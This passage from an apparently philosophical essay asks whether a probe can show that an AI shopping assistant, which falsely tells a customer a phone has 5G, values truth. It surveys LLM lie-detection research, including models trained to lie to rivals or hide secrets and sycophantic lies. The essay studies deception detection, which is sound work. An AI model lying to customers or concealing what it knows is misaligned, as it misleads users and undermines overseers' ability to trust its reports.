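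The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a different deep account of desire in 2004, which identifies desire with a role in learning. To want something is to have a representation of it that feeds into a reward system, which sends out a signal that strengthens whatever led to the reward. In humans, this signal involves the brain chemical dopamine. Schroeder rejects what he calls the standard theory, on which wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. Desires move people to act, and satisfying them usually brings pleasure, but he treats both as typical effects of desire.

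Schroeder's theory handles the case of the severely depressed mother well. On his theory, she would still want her children to be safe if news of their safety still produced a learning signal in her brain. Schroeder can therefore point to something that has survived the illness instead of treating the illness as an excuse.

A language model's rewards in post-training usually come from a separate program, and they usually stop once the model is in use. A strict reading of the theory therefore has the odd result that a shopping assistant with fixed weights wants nothing, whatever its activations are. On a looser reading, researchers could count what a model learns within a single conversation. They would then look for a component that responds when the assistant represents the customer as knowing the truth, and whose response makes the assistant more likely to repeat what it has just done.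 A truth probe does not test for such a component.

### The argument from explanation

Behind these theories is a general argument, which runs as follows for the shopping assistant.

1. Attitudes explain behaviour. If the assistant values truth, that is why it tells customers about a phone's faults.
2. Whatever explains a pattern of behaviour cannot be that pattern. "It tells the truth because it is disposed to tell the truth" explains nothing.
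3. What does explain the pattern is some state inside the assistant that produces it.
4. So valuing truth is that internal state.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a causal version of the argument. A disposition does nothing until an event triggers it, as a fragile glass stays whole until something hits it. They think that for belief, this event is the activation of a mental representation. A dispositionalist could answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If that is a brain state, they reply, no single type of brain state corresponds to a given belief, so the explanation becomes an enormous list of alternative brain states. If it is a psychological state, they argue, the only candidates are representations, so the dispositionalist has accepted representationalism.

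Schwitzgebel answers that "because" need not introduce an underlying cause. The glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. The slope of a curve increases because its equation is exponential, but the equation doesn't cause the increase. So it can be true that the assistant mentions a fault because it values truth, even if valuing truth is a pattern of dispositions.

This also weakens the second premise. A pattern can help explain one of its instances, even though it cannot explain itself. If a customer learns that the assistant mentioned a phone's weak battery because it values truth, they also learn that this was no accident and that the assistant would probably mention the faults of other phones too.

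Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant something like this for personality traits. They say that knowing someone is conscientious can help us understand why she has no credit card debt. They deny only that conscientiousness is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, as they think a belief is. This concession matters because valuing honesty is closer to a trait than to a belief. If "she values honesty" explains her behaviour in the way that "she is conscientious" does, their argument gives no reason to identify her valuing with an internal state. They could still reply that a deeper theory might provide one, since they suggest that a fuller account of traits might one day reduce traits to mental structures too.

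Schwitzgebel has not always been consistent about what such a discovery would mean. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism once scientists could point to the structure people have when they believe that their daughter is at school. That makes his view sound as if it depends on how cognitive science turns out. His later essay on superficialism is firmer and holds that even a complete account of how human brains produce extraversion would not show what extraversion is. Only this later position rules out step 5 in principle, because on the earlier one the discovery of a "valuing truth" structure could change his mind.

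### Whether the objections to belief carry over

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that most beliefs have no characteristic pattern of dispositions. ("Dispositional stereotype" is Schwitzgebel's term for a dispositional profile.) Like Chisholm, they stress that what people do with a belief depends on their other attitudes. For example, Socrates believed that his cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it.

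Schwitzgebel would say that a belief's typical dispositions hold only if all else is equal. Moore and Botterill think this works only for convenient examples, such as the belief that there is beer in the fridge, where most people want similar things. One person who believes it is 6.30 a.m. gets out of bed, another goes back to sleep, and people at an airport or on a battlefield act differently again. Most people who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena do nothing about it, except perhaps say so when asked, if they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill compare dispositionalism to defining the distance between two towns as the time it takes to travel between them, although that time also depends on how a person travels.

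This is a serious problem for a dispositional account of step 3 of the argument about the phone, the claim that the assistant knowingly says something false. But Moore and Botterill accept that personality traits have typical dispositions. They say that greed shows itself in a definite way, whereas a belief is only information, and how a person uses it depends on their attitudes.

They do not discuss valuing, but by this test it belongs with greed. Someone who hears that a colleague believes the accounts are wrong has little idea what the colleague will do, but can make a good guess after hearing that the colleague also values honesty. One could therefore consistently accept their whole case against Schwitzgebel on belief and still be a superficialist about valuing. On this mixed view, a good enough probe might establish what the assistant believes about the phone, but whether the assistant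 values truth would remain a separate question about its dispositions.

### Three problems for representationalism

Schwitzgebel raises three objections to representationalism, which he calls the problems of causal specification, tacit belief and indiscrete belief. Each has a counterpart for valuing.

The problem of causal specification is about which representations cause an action. Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles in the usual place, and so on. If such beliefs can differ in nine details, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. A strict representationalist has to say that some exact subset of these beliefs caused her to get up, but Schwitzgebel thinks there is no such fact.

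Suppose the shopping assistant warns a customer about a phone's weak battery. It might do so because it values truth, openness with customers, or buyers knowing what they are paying for. Must one of these be the exact cause? With a language model, a representationalist can at least propose suppressing one candidate representation to see whether the warning disappears.

Results so far suggest that representations in models may not correspond exactly to our words for them. Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying it made the model talk obsessively about the bridge, but other bridges could also activate it. A feature labelled "valuing truth" could match its label just as loosely. A representationalist can accept this by saying that the model's representations are less specific than our descriptions,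 but then several descriptions of the model's values will fit a single representation equally well.

The problem of tacit belief concerns which beliefs the mind stores. Schwitzgebel believes there are eight planets. Does he also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than eleven, and fewer than 127? Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments could answer such questions. Other things being equal, people should be quicker to use a stored belief than one they have to infer, so they should agree faster that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127.

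The reply works less well for values. A woman who values honesty probably values honest tax returns, honest references for former employees, and honest answers to her dentist. These specific values don't follow from her general one the way "fewer than 127" follows from "eight". If a friend asks whether a surprise party is dishonest, she may have to decide, and a slow answer would show only that she had none ready. A superficialist does not need to say which of these values she had stored, because on that view her values depend on how she would act and feel in each situation.

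The problem of indiscrete belief is about change and partial cases. If a journalist gradually stops caring about accuracy over twenty years, it seems absurd to ask on which day the representation left her desire box. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer a similar question about belief by distinguishing storage from access. A person who is slowly forgetting an old friend's name may still have it stored, but need more and more prompting to retrieve it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think people store beliefs in separate fragments that can contradict each other. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a certain railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel.

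Here the deep account has an advantage. The shopping assistant described earlier is truthful with staff and lies to customers. A superficialist may call this in-between valuing* and ask nothing further. A representationalist will ask whether the assistant has one value that it fails to access in sales conversations, or two values that conflict. If access is the problem, a reminder about honesty might stop the lies. If the values conflict, the assistant might lie despite the reminder. How the assistant would respond to a reminder is itself a disposition, so a superficialist can rightly count it as part of the pattern, but the idea of looking for it came from a theory about internal structure.

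### Right behaviour, wrong insides

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

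Suppose scrupulously honest programmers build a shopping assistant that contains only an enormous list of lines to print. It would answer questions truthfully, point out faults and clear up misunderstandings. A representationalist would say it values nothing, because it has no representation of the customer's knowledge that works as a goal.

Some superficialists have to disagree. Schwitzgebel notes that, for behaviourists and interpretationists, even a creature made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act exactly as a believer does. He can deny that such a machine fully believes, because on his own view a machine with no experiences could at best be an in-between case. But this reply depends on the machine's lack of feeling, not on how it is built, so it doesn't help with valuing*, which leaves feeling out. The machine would meet the conditions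 for valuing* truthfulness, and a customer who trusted it about 5G would not be misled. A superficialist should accept that it values* truthfulness.

Block's example also proves less than a representationalist needs. It suggests that one kind of internal structure, a giant list, rules out having a mind. Someone could accept this and still think many other structures would be enough, including some that contain no representation of honesty.

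Nobody will ever encounter such a machine. If customers had only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, a conversation of twenty messages could go 10^60 ways, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Any real system that behaves well across so many conversations must produce its answers in a more compact way. So even for a deep theorist, good behaviour over a wide range of situations is evidence about a system's internal structure.

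There is also direct evidence that neural networks do more than look up answers. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers trained a version of it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it played those games as well as the others. In another experiment, a network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method and then discarded what it had memorised.

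### A value with nothing stored behind it

Daniel Dennett's example from 1978 is the reverse of Block's. A programmer remarks that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. Knowing this helps when playing against the program. Yet the program contains nothing like the instruction "get the queen out early". The tendency emerges from many other rules.

It seems natural to say that the chess program wants to get its queen out early, but a simple version of representationalism implies that it doesn't, because nothing in the program represents that goal. Fodor answered that a mind has to represent the contents of its thoughts but can follow a rule without representing it. On this view, getting the queen out early would be a rule that the program in effect follows.

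Fodor's answer may save representationalism about belief, but it is awkward for representationalism about valuing. Honest people rarely think about honesty. They think about what to tell the customer or the tax office, and their honesty shows in which options they take seriously. If valuing honesty is more like a rule that guides a person's thinking than like one of their thoughts, then on Fodor's answer someone can value honesty without representing it.

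Dennett's example only partly favours the superficialist, however. Suppose the program scores each position by how many squares its pieces can reach. The queen can reach the most, so the program usually brings it out early. A programmer who read the code would say that the program wants mobility and that bringing the queen out is a side effect. A superficialist can reach the same conclusion by testing more positions. When moving a bishop would open up more squares, the program moves the bishop instead, which fits wanting mobility better than wanting its queen out. Reading the code is much quicker, and it shows which positions to test.

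A similar check would help with a truthful shopping assistant. Its truthfulness might be a side effect of avoiding complaints, since customers complain when they discover a lie. Evidence from inside the model might be the first sign of this, and a superficialist could then test it by giving the assistant chances to tell lies that no customer would discover.

### Intermediate positions

Several philosophers give internal structure some role in valuing without reducing valuing to a stored representation. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. *AI Wellbeing* points out that this is not very informative until someone specifies the role. If the role comes from common sense, functionalism can come very close to Schwitzgebel's view. If it comes from the science of human cognition, the result is the psychofunctionalism of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum,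 which may exclude AI systems because they work so differently from people.

*AI Wellbeing* also distinguishes wide dispositionalism, which counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, from narrow dispositionalism, which does not. Schwitzgebel's view is wide. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's narrow definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, an assistant that says the phone has 5G while believing it doesn't is not acting on a desire for the customer to know the truth.

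*AI Wellbeing* raises a doubt about the wide version. A person could be moved entirely by duty and take no pleasure in doing the right thing, yet it seems wrong to say that this person has no desire to do it. Schwitzgebel can answer that taking pleasure is only one of many dispositions in the profile. The doubt is a bigger problem for the hedonic theory of desire, which says that wanting something to be so is just being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so.

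Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They argue that language models have internal representations according to most leading theories of representation. They leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act, mainly because small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a stable goal.

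They suggest two ways round this difficulty. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The assistant that lies to a customer and the one that tells staff the truth would be two agents, and asking what "the assistant" values would be a mistake. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varying answers, some of which would be lies. To choose between these suggestions, researchers would have to test whether one goal predicts the assistant's behaviour in new conversations.

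Chalmers proposes a research programme called propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Its long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of what a system aims at and takes to be true. A log for the shopping assistant might list the goal of selling the phone, a 95% confidence that it lacks 5G, and the action of telling the customer that it has 5G. Chalmers does not require anything like sentences inside the system, and he allows "generalised" attitudes that need no mind, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees.

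He uses two kinds of principle to decide what an internal state represents, one about the information the state carries about the world and one about how the system uses it. Probes mostly measure information, but whether a state is a goal depends on its use, so a thought log would need evidence about what the state leads the system to do.

### What each account says about step 5

According to step 5, the internal state found by the probe settles whether the assistant values truth, whatever else the assistant is disposed to do.

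| Account | What would make it true that the assistant values truth | Verdict on step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Its dispositions to act, feel and think | False. The reading is evidence about some of these dispositions |
| Narrow dispositionalism | Its dispositions to act and think | False, for the same reason |
| Representationalism (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A stored representation that plays the role of a goal and obeys the relevant laws | False of this reading. A different internal state could settle it |
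| Reward theory (Schroeder) | A reward system that treats the customer's knowing the truth as a reward | False. The probe measures nothing about reward |
| Functionalism | A state with the right causes and effects | False unless the reading also establishes the state's role |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Internal representations together with stable dispositions to act | False. The reading bears mainly on the representations |
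| Chalmers | Facts about the whole system and, on many theories, its surroundings | False of one reading. A full thought log might settle it |

None of these accounts accepts step 5 as it stands. Even Moore and Botterill, who are representationalists about belief, warn against treating the presence of a representation as settling what someone really believes. A representationalist could accept a revised step 5 about a lasting state that works as the assistant's goal. But to show that a state works as a goal, researchers would have to change it and see how the assistant then behaved with different customers, products and incentives, and a superficialist would ask for much the same experiments.

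## What a truth probe measures

A truth probe only learns to reproduce the labels in its training examples. If something else correlated with truth in those examples, such as what the model was supposed to say, the probe may have learned to detect that instead. Step 1 of the argument about the shopping assistant may therefore be wrong to treat the probe's output, "false", as showing that the assistant represents "this phone has 5G" as false.

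### How researchers found truth directions

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to use a model's activations to distinguish true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", and it did so with high accuracy. Collin Burns and colleagues did something similar without labels, by searching the activations for a pattern that gave logically consistent answers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that one direction in the activations, which researchers call a truth direction, separated true statements from false ones across topics and sentence structures.

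Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the accuracy of the same kind of classifier on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This failure led Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, to propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

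- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they are consistent with each other, survive rephrasing, and extend to sentences built with "and" or "not".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on the representation, as it would on a belief, in working out what to say.

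A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on many accounts of belief, believers need no internal representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models because they think the models' behaviour provides limited evidence, and because researchers can examine and change every activation. A superficialist can therefore accept the four requirements as standards for a good instrument.

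### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, shows with a simple game that a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. The model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user says they are an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

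| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The ally trials, where the model is honest, can't show whether a probe fitted on them tracks the secret bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are the same on every ally trial. A researcher who wanted a prescribed-answer probe would use the same activations and labels as one who wanted a truth probe, and would get the same probe.

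The rival trials can. AUROC is the chance that a positive example outscores a negative one. For a truth probe, the positive examples are trials where the bit is 1. For a prescribed-answer probe on rival trials, they are trials where the bit is 0. Every pair of rival trials that the probe ranks correctly under one name is therefore a pair it ranks wrongly under the other, and ties count as half either way. So on rival trials:

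AUROC as a prescribed-answer probe = 1 − AUROC as a truth probe

Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 have scores of −1.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 have scores of 0.3 and 2.0. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu rewarded Google's Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged 0.006 as truth probes over three training runs, so they tracked the prescribed answer almost perfectly, at 0.994. The true bit was still recoverable from the same activations, since probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000. The 0.006 alone therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. The probes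 fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, including lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

A probe fitted on honest answers does not always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In a simpler version of the game, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfect on ally trials, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials. Testing them on more honest answers would not have revealed this difference.

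The main limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may only be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work the bit out, for example by comparing the number of items in two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but the probe for an inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model lied reliably about an inferred bit, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model lies consistently about something it has to work out.

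The shopping assistant has the same problem, because its product sheet lists the phone as lacking 5G. A probe might detect a trace of that line without detecting any assessment of the assistant's reply. A better test would use a sheet that gave only the phone's radio frequencies and left the assistant to work out whether they included 5G.

The probe might also be measuring whether the assistant said what it was supposed to say, rather than whether it said something true. Nobody told the assistant to lie, so the expected answer was also the true one. An output of "false" could therefore mean that the reply contradicts what the assistant believes about the phone, or only that it departs from how an assistant should answer.

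### Role-play, obedience and wording

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for confusions of this kind in eight published probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as the default assistant and as fifteen characters with false beliefs, including a medieval physician and an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. In Llama 3.3 70B, most probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

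Only the false answers came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after those instructions. One probe works by asking the model "Did you lie?" and examining the model's activations as it replies. With this change, the probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing.

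In a separate test, giving the true answer conflicted with following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as truer than the correct one. The remaining probe did well on this test but ranked the characters' falsehoods above the assistant's true answers.

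Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe whose training examples included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 on the characters' answers under shared instructions, and 1.000 on the obedience test and two others. They had designed the training examples to remove the confusions that those three tests measure, so the 0.976 is more impressive than the perfect scores. Other confusions probably remain. With the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers.

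A probe may also respond to how likely the model is to give an answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all the ways a model could express the same answer. They propose that directions named after truth, safety or bias follow these totals. In one experiment, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model was more likely to give. These probes could still pick out correct answers to new questions. Probes trained to recognise correct answers did badly when the model had given higher probability to the wrong answers in the training questions.

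Likelihood cannot explain every probe's success. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues made false answers more likely than true ones by giving the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded mistakes. Their own probe and two earlier ones still ranked every true answer above every false one.

When likelihood does explain a probe's success, a superficialist has little reason to object, because the probe would then be measuring how disposed the model is to give an answer, which is one of the dispositions that make up a belief. A result in *Not One Belief* (2026) fits this reading. The researchers fitted a probe when Qwen2.5-7B gave its first answer, then left the probe unchanged as the user spoke again. The probe's output moved with the answer the model kept.

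Lies and honest replies also tend to use different words, so a probe can detect the wording instead of the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with hazardous questions that a model sometimes claims it can't answer. Some of these denials are lies, because the model gives the right answer in other circumstances. In Llama 3.3 70B, 78 lies and 112 honest denials were exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

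They first tested directions built by subtracting the average activations of honest role-played characters from those of deceptive ones. On the identical sentences, the three main directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. Random directions normally scored as high as 0.733, so the role-play directions showed no special ability to detect these lies. One of them scored 0.919 on the full set of replies, but checking whether a reply denied knowledge scored 0.916 without using any activations.

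A direction built to measure knowledge did better. Al Zami and colleagues derived it by comparing activations for 60 questions that the model could answer with those for 60 that nobody could answer, with the same scripted denials after both sets. It scored 0.793 on Llama's identical sentences. It also beat random directions on Mistral (0.840 to 0.755) and, narrowly, on Qwen. It did not beat them on Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies.

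This is some evidence that activations reveal more about what a model knows than its words do. But the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, and the direction might reflect a difference between the questions. A test of the shopping assistant would need a similar control. "Yes, this phone has 5G" is true of some phones in the catalogue and false of others, so a researcher could check whether the probe distinguishes true replies from false ones when the words are identical. Ideally, the phones would differ only in whether they have 5G.

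### One truth direction or several

A probe that passed these tests on phones might still fail on other subjects, or on the same facts in different words. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations for statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of that form. But between layers 4 and 10, they classified almost all true negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as false, and almost all false ones as true. By the middle layers, they classified both forms well.

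The right layer to probe also depends on the subject. Probes could read truth at early layers for simple facts, but only at much later layers for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". A probe can therefore fail the coherence standard at one layer and do much better at another. A researcher who reports a reading of the phone reply from a single layer should say whether nearby layers give the same result.

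Ying and colleagues tested uniformity with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes fitted to any one kind generally worked on the others, but did little better than chance on lies told to agree with a user. To collect these lies, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a different answer. The model gave up its original answer in 8.5% of cases. They paired each of these lies with a case in which the same expert preferred the model's own answer.

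A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together performed well on each of them. So the activations do contain a somewhat general direction, but researchers found it only by including every kind in the training examples. They can't be sure it covers a kind of lie they haven't thought of.

Post-training seems to make agreeable lies harder for these probes to detect. In a comparison using somewhat different probe settings, probes fitted to ordinary truths scored 0.74 on agreeable lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat model. In the phone case, a customer who asks about 5G may be hoping for a yes. If the assistant said yes to please them, its reply is the kind of lie that probes fitted to ordinary truths detect worst.

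Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because people would find it very hard to locate and interpret a representation that took a different form for every subject. They accept that a model might track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, without a single belief-like representation. For a superficialist, such a model could fully count as a believer, though it would be difficult to probe.

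### Whether the model uses what the probe detects

A probe could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and still detect information that makes no difference to what the model says. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a published truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to judge statements wrongly. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into thousands of components called features. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's direction, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

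Next, they removed small groups of features. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of what the probe relied on therefore affected the model's answers, but most of it had little effect.

In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 of the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model became more likely to say "False" regardless of the facts, but no more accurate, so removing the features did not make it honest again.

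A direction that is good for detecting truth can be poor for changing what a model says. Jayabahu added the direction from the successful mixed probe to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, and at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. In a Gemma model that lied under instruction, the ally-fitted direction was much worse at detecting truth but changed the answers more. Ying and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding directions specific to one kind of truth mostly made the model slightly more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while adding the most general direction slightly reduced that confidence. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence the output.

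*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports the same separation in another model, Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but using it to intervene on the model did not affect the mechanism that maintained the false answer.

Despite these failures, a model may still use what it represents. The researchers may have changed the wrong layer, or the model may hold the same information in several places. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. The assistant might use its representation that the phone lacks 5G to lie convincingly, so altering that representation need not change its reply to the customer. A fairer test would be to alter the representation and then have a staff member ask for a list of 5G phones. If the phone now appeared on the list, the assistant had been using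 the representation as a belief.

A probe can decode information that the model never uses, which is a bigger problem for representationalists than for superficialists. A representationalist needs the probe to find a state that plays the causal role of a belief, and unused information doesn't play that role. A superficialist can treat the probe's reading as evidence as long as it reliably correlates with what the assistant would tell staff, what it would infer, and which phones it would recommend. But a correlation without a known cause can break down in new situations, as the results on agreeable lies show, so superficialists also have reason to want tests of whether the model uses the information.

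### What researchers check the probes against

To score a lie detector, researchers need to know when the model is lying, which requires knowing what it believes. Von Klinski and colleagues put each question to the default assistant five times, with no incentive to lie, and discarded any question on which its answers did not agree with the facts. They counted the remaining consistent answers as its beliefs. Al Zami and colleagues also take a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing is pushing it to lie. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers before any expert gave an opinion, and this record served a similar purpose.

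Consistently asserting something when there is no reason to lie is a disposition, and it is close to the first of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, his term for belief with no commitment to consciousness. In these studies, the researchers also judged the probes against this disposition. When a probe's result conflicted with what the default assistant consistently said, they concluded that the probe had failed, not that it had revealed what the model really believed.

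This favours superficialism, at least as an account of how researchers use the word "believes". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses no internal measurements and tests whether the beliefs a model reports predict its decisions. It leaves open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

A defender of a deep account can reply that researchers may use behaviour to calibrate an instrument even if what it measures does not consist in behaviour. People once marked the scale of a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and boiling water, but temperature does not consist in what ice and water do. Once thermometers were good enough, people used them to correct the standard, after finding that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Similarly, researchers might calibrate a probe on answers a model gives under no pressure and later have good reason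 to trust the probe over some of those answers.

The reply is right that using a disposition to check a probe does not show that belief consists in dispositions. But a superficialist can also accept a probe's result over a model's answers, because answering questions is only part of the dispositional profile of a belief. A model might deny a fact to everyone, even when it has no reason to lie, while a probe that has proved reliable elsewhere indicates that the model represents the fact as true. If the model also relied on the fact when making plans, both sides could agree that the model believed it and that the questioning had been too narrow.

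A deep theorist and a superficialist would disagree only if the model would never rely on the fact in any situation. The deep theorist might say that the model has a belief it never expresses, if the internal state still had the right causal role. The superficialist would say that the probe had found stored information but not a belief. Studies that define a model's belief by its unpressured answers cannot show which description is right, because that definition rules out cases where the two conflict.

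Some models trained to keep a secret come closer to such a conflict. Al Zami and colleagues tested versions of Llama and Mistral that other researchers had trained to deny knowing a user's gender. On Llama, their knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials slightly better than random directions did, scoring 0.861 against 0.824. On Mistral it scored 0.440, below chance, while random directions reached 0.765. Results this uneven don't yet justify trusting the probe over what a model consistently says and does.

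## Representing the truth and valuing the truth

Suppose the truth probe is sound, and the assistant does represent "this phone has 5G" as false. Whether the assistant values truth depends on what it does with such information, especially whether it treats the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it.

People who know the same facts can value the truth differently. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) writes that for most people, the falsity of a statement is a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. For someone who lies for the pleasure of deceiving, it is a reason to make the statement. For a bullshitter, Frankfurt's term for someone indifferent to whether what they say is true, it is no reason either way. An honest person, a liar and a bullshitter could be equally certain that the phone lacks 5G.

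A sound probe is therefore much better evidence for step 3 of the argument about the phone, that the assistant knowingly says something false, than for step 4, that the assistant does not value truth or values something else more.

### Five speakers with the same reading

Suppose five shop workers have read on the product sheet that a phone lacks 5G, but each says, "Yes, this phone has 5G." If truth probes worked on people, they would classify that statement as false for all five workers.

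The liar wants the customer to believe that the phone has 5G, because then the customer will buy it. The bullshitter also wants the sale, but would have said yes whatever was on the sheet. The actor is playing a dishonest salesman in a staff training video. The worker under duress has a manager beside him who has threatened to withhold a month's wages if he loses the sale. The kind worker is talking to a widow who will never need 5G and is proud that her late husband chose her a phone that had it.

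The actor is an exception to step 3, or at least to its spirit. Frankfurt describes "bull sessions", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex and everyone understands that they may not mean what they say. Actors and their audiences have a similar understanding, so an actor can say a sentence he knows to be false without asserting it. This exception does not cover the shopping assistant, because its customer expects a real answer.

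A bullshitter could share the reading too, because knowing a fact does not require caring about it. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt held that a bullshitter's statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor on a belief that it is false. But Stokke and Fallis (2025) point out in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* that he later accepted that lying and bullshitting can overlap. Advertisers who don't care what is true may still know something bad about their product, and if they deny it, they are lying as well as bullshitting.

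The speakers differ in what they would typically do in other circumstances.

| Speaker | If lying would gain nothing | If the customer needs 5G for work | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar | Tells the truth | Makes the lie more convincing | Minds only if someone finds out |
| Bullshitter | Says whatever comes easily | Says whatever will close the sale | Gives it no thought |
| Actor | Tells the truth when not performing | Steps out of the role | Would be alarmed if a customer had believed him |
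| Worker under duress | Tells the truth | Looks for a safe way to warn the customer | Regrets it, and contacts the customer once the threat has passed |
| Kind worker | Tells the truth | Corrects himself | Wishes he had found something true to say instead |

None of these dispositions is enough to show that a speaker values the truth. Most liars tell the truth when a lie would gain them nothing. Regret is better evidence, but a liar can also regret being caught. Valuing* leaves out feeling, so researchers would have to look for what regret usually leads to, such as admitting the falsehood and taking more care next time.

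Frankfurt thinks a liar has some respect for the truth, because a liar has to keep track of it to lie well. This is respect only in a thin sense, since a burglar studies alarm systems closely without valuing them. A liar may value knowing the truth, but someone who values truthfulness also cares whether other people know it.

### Outweighed or absent

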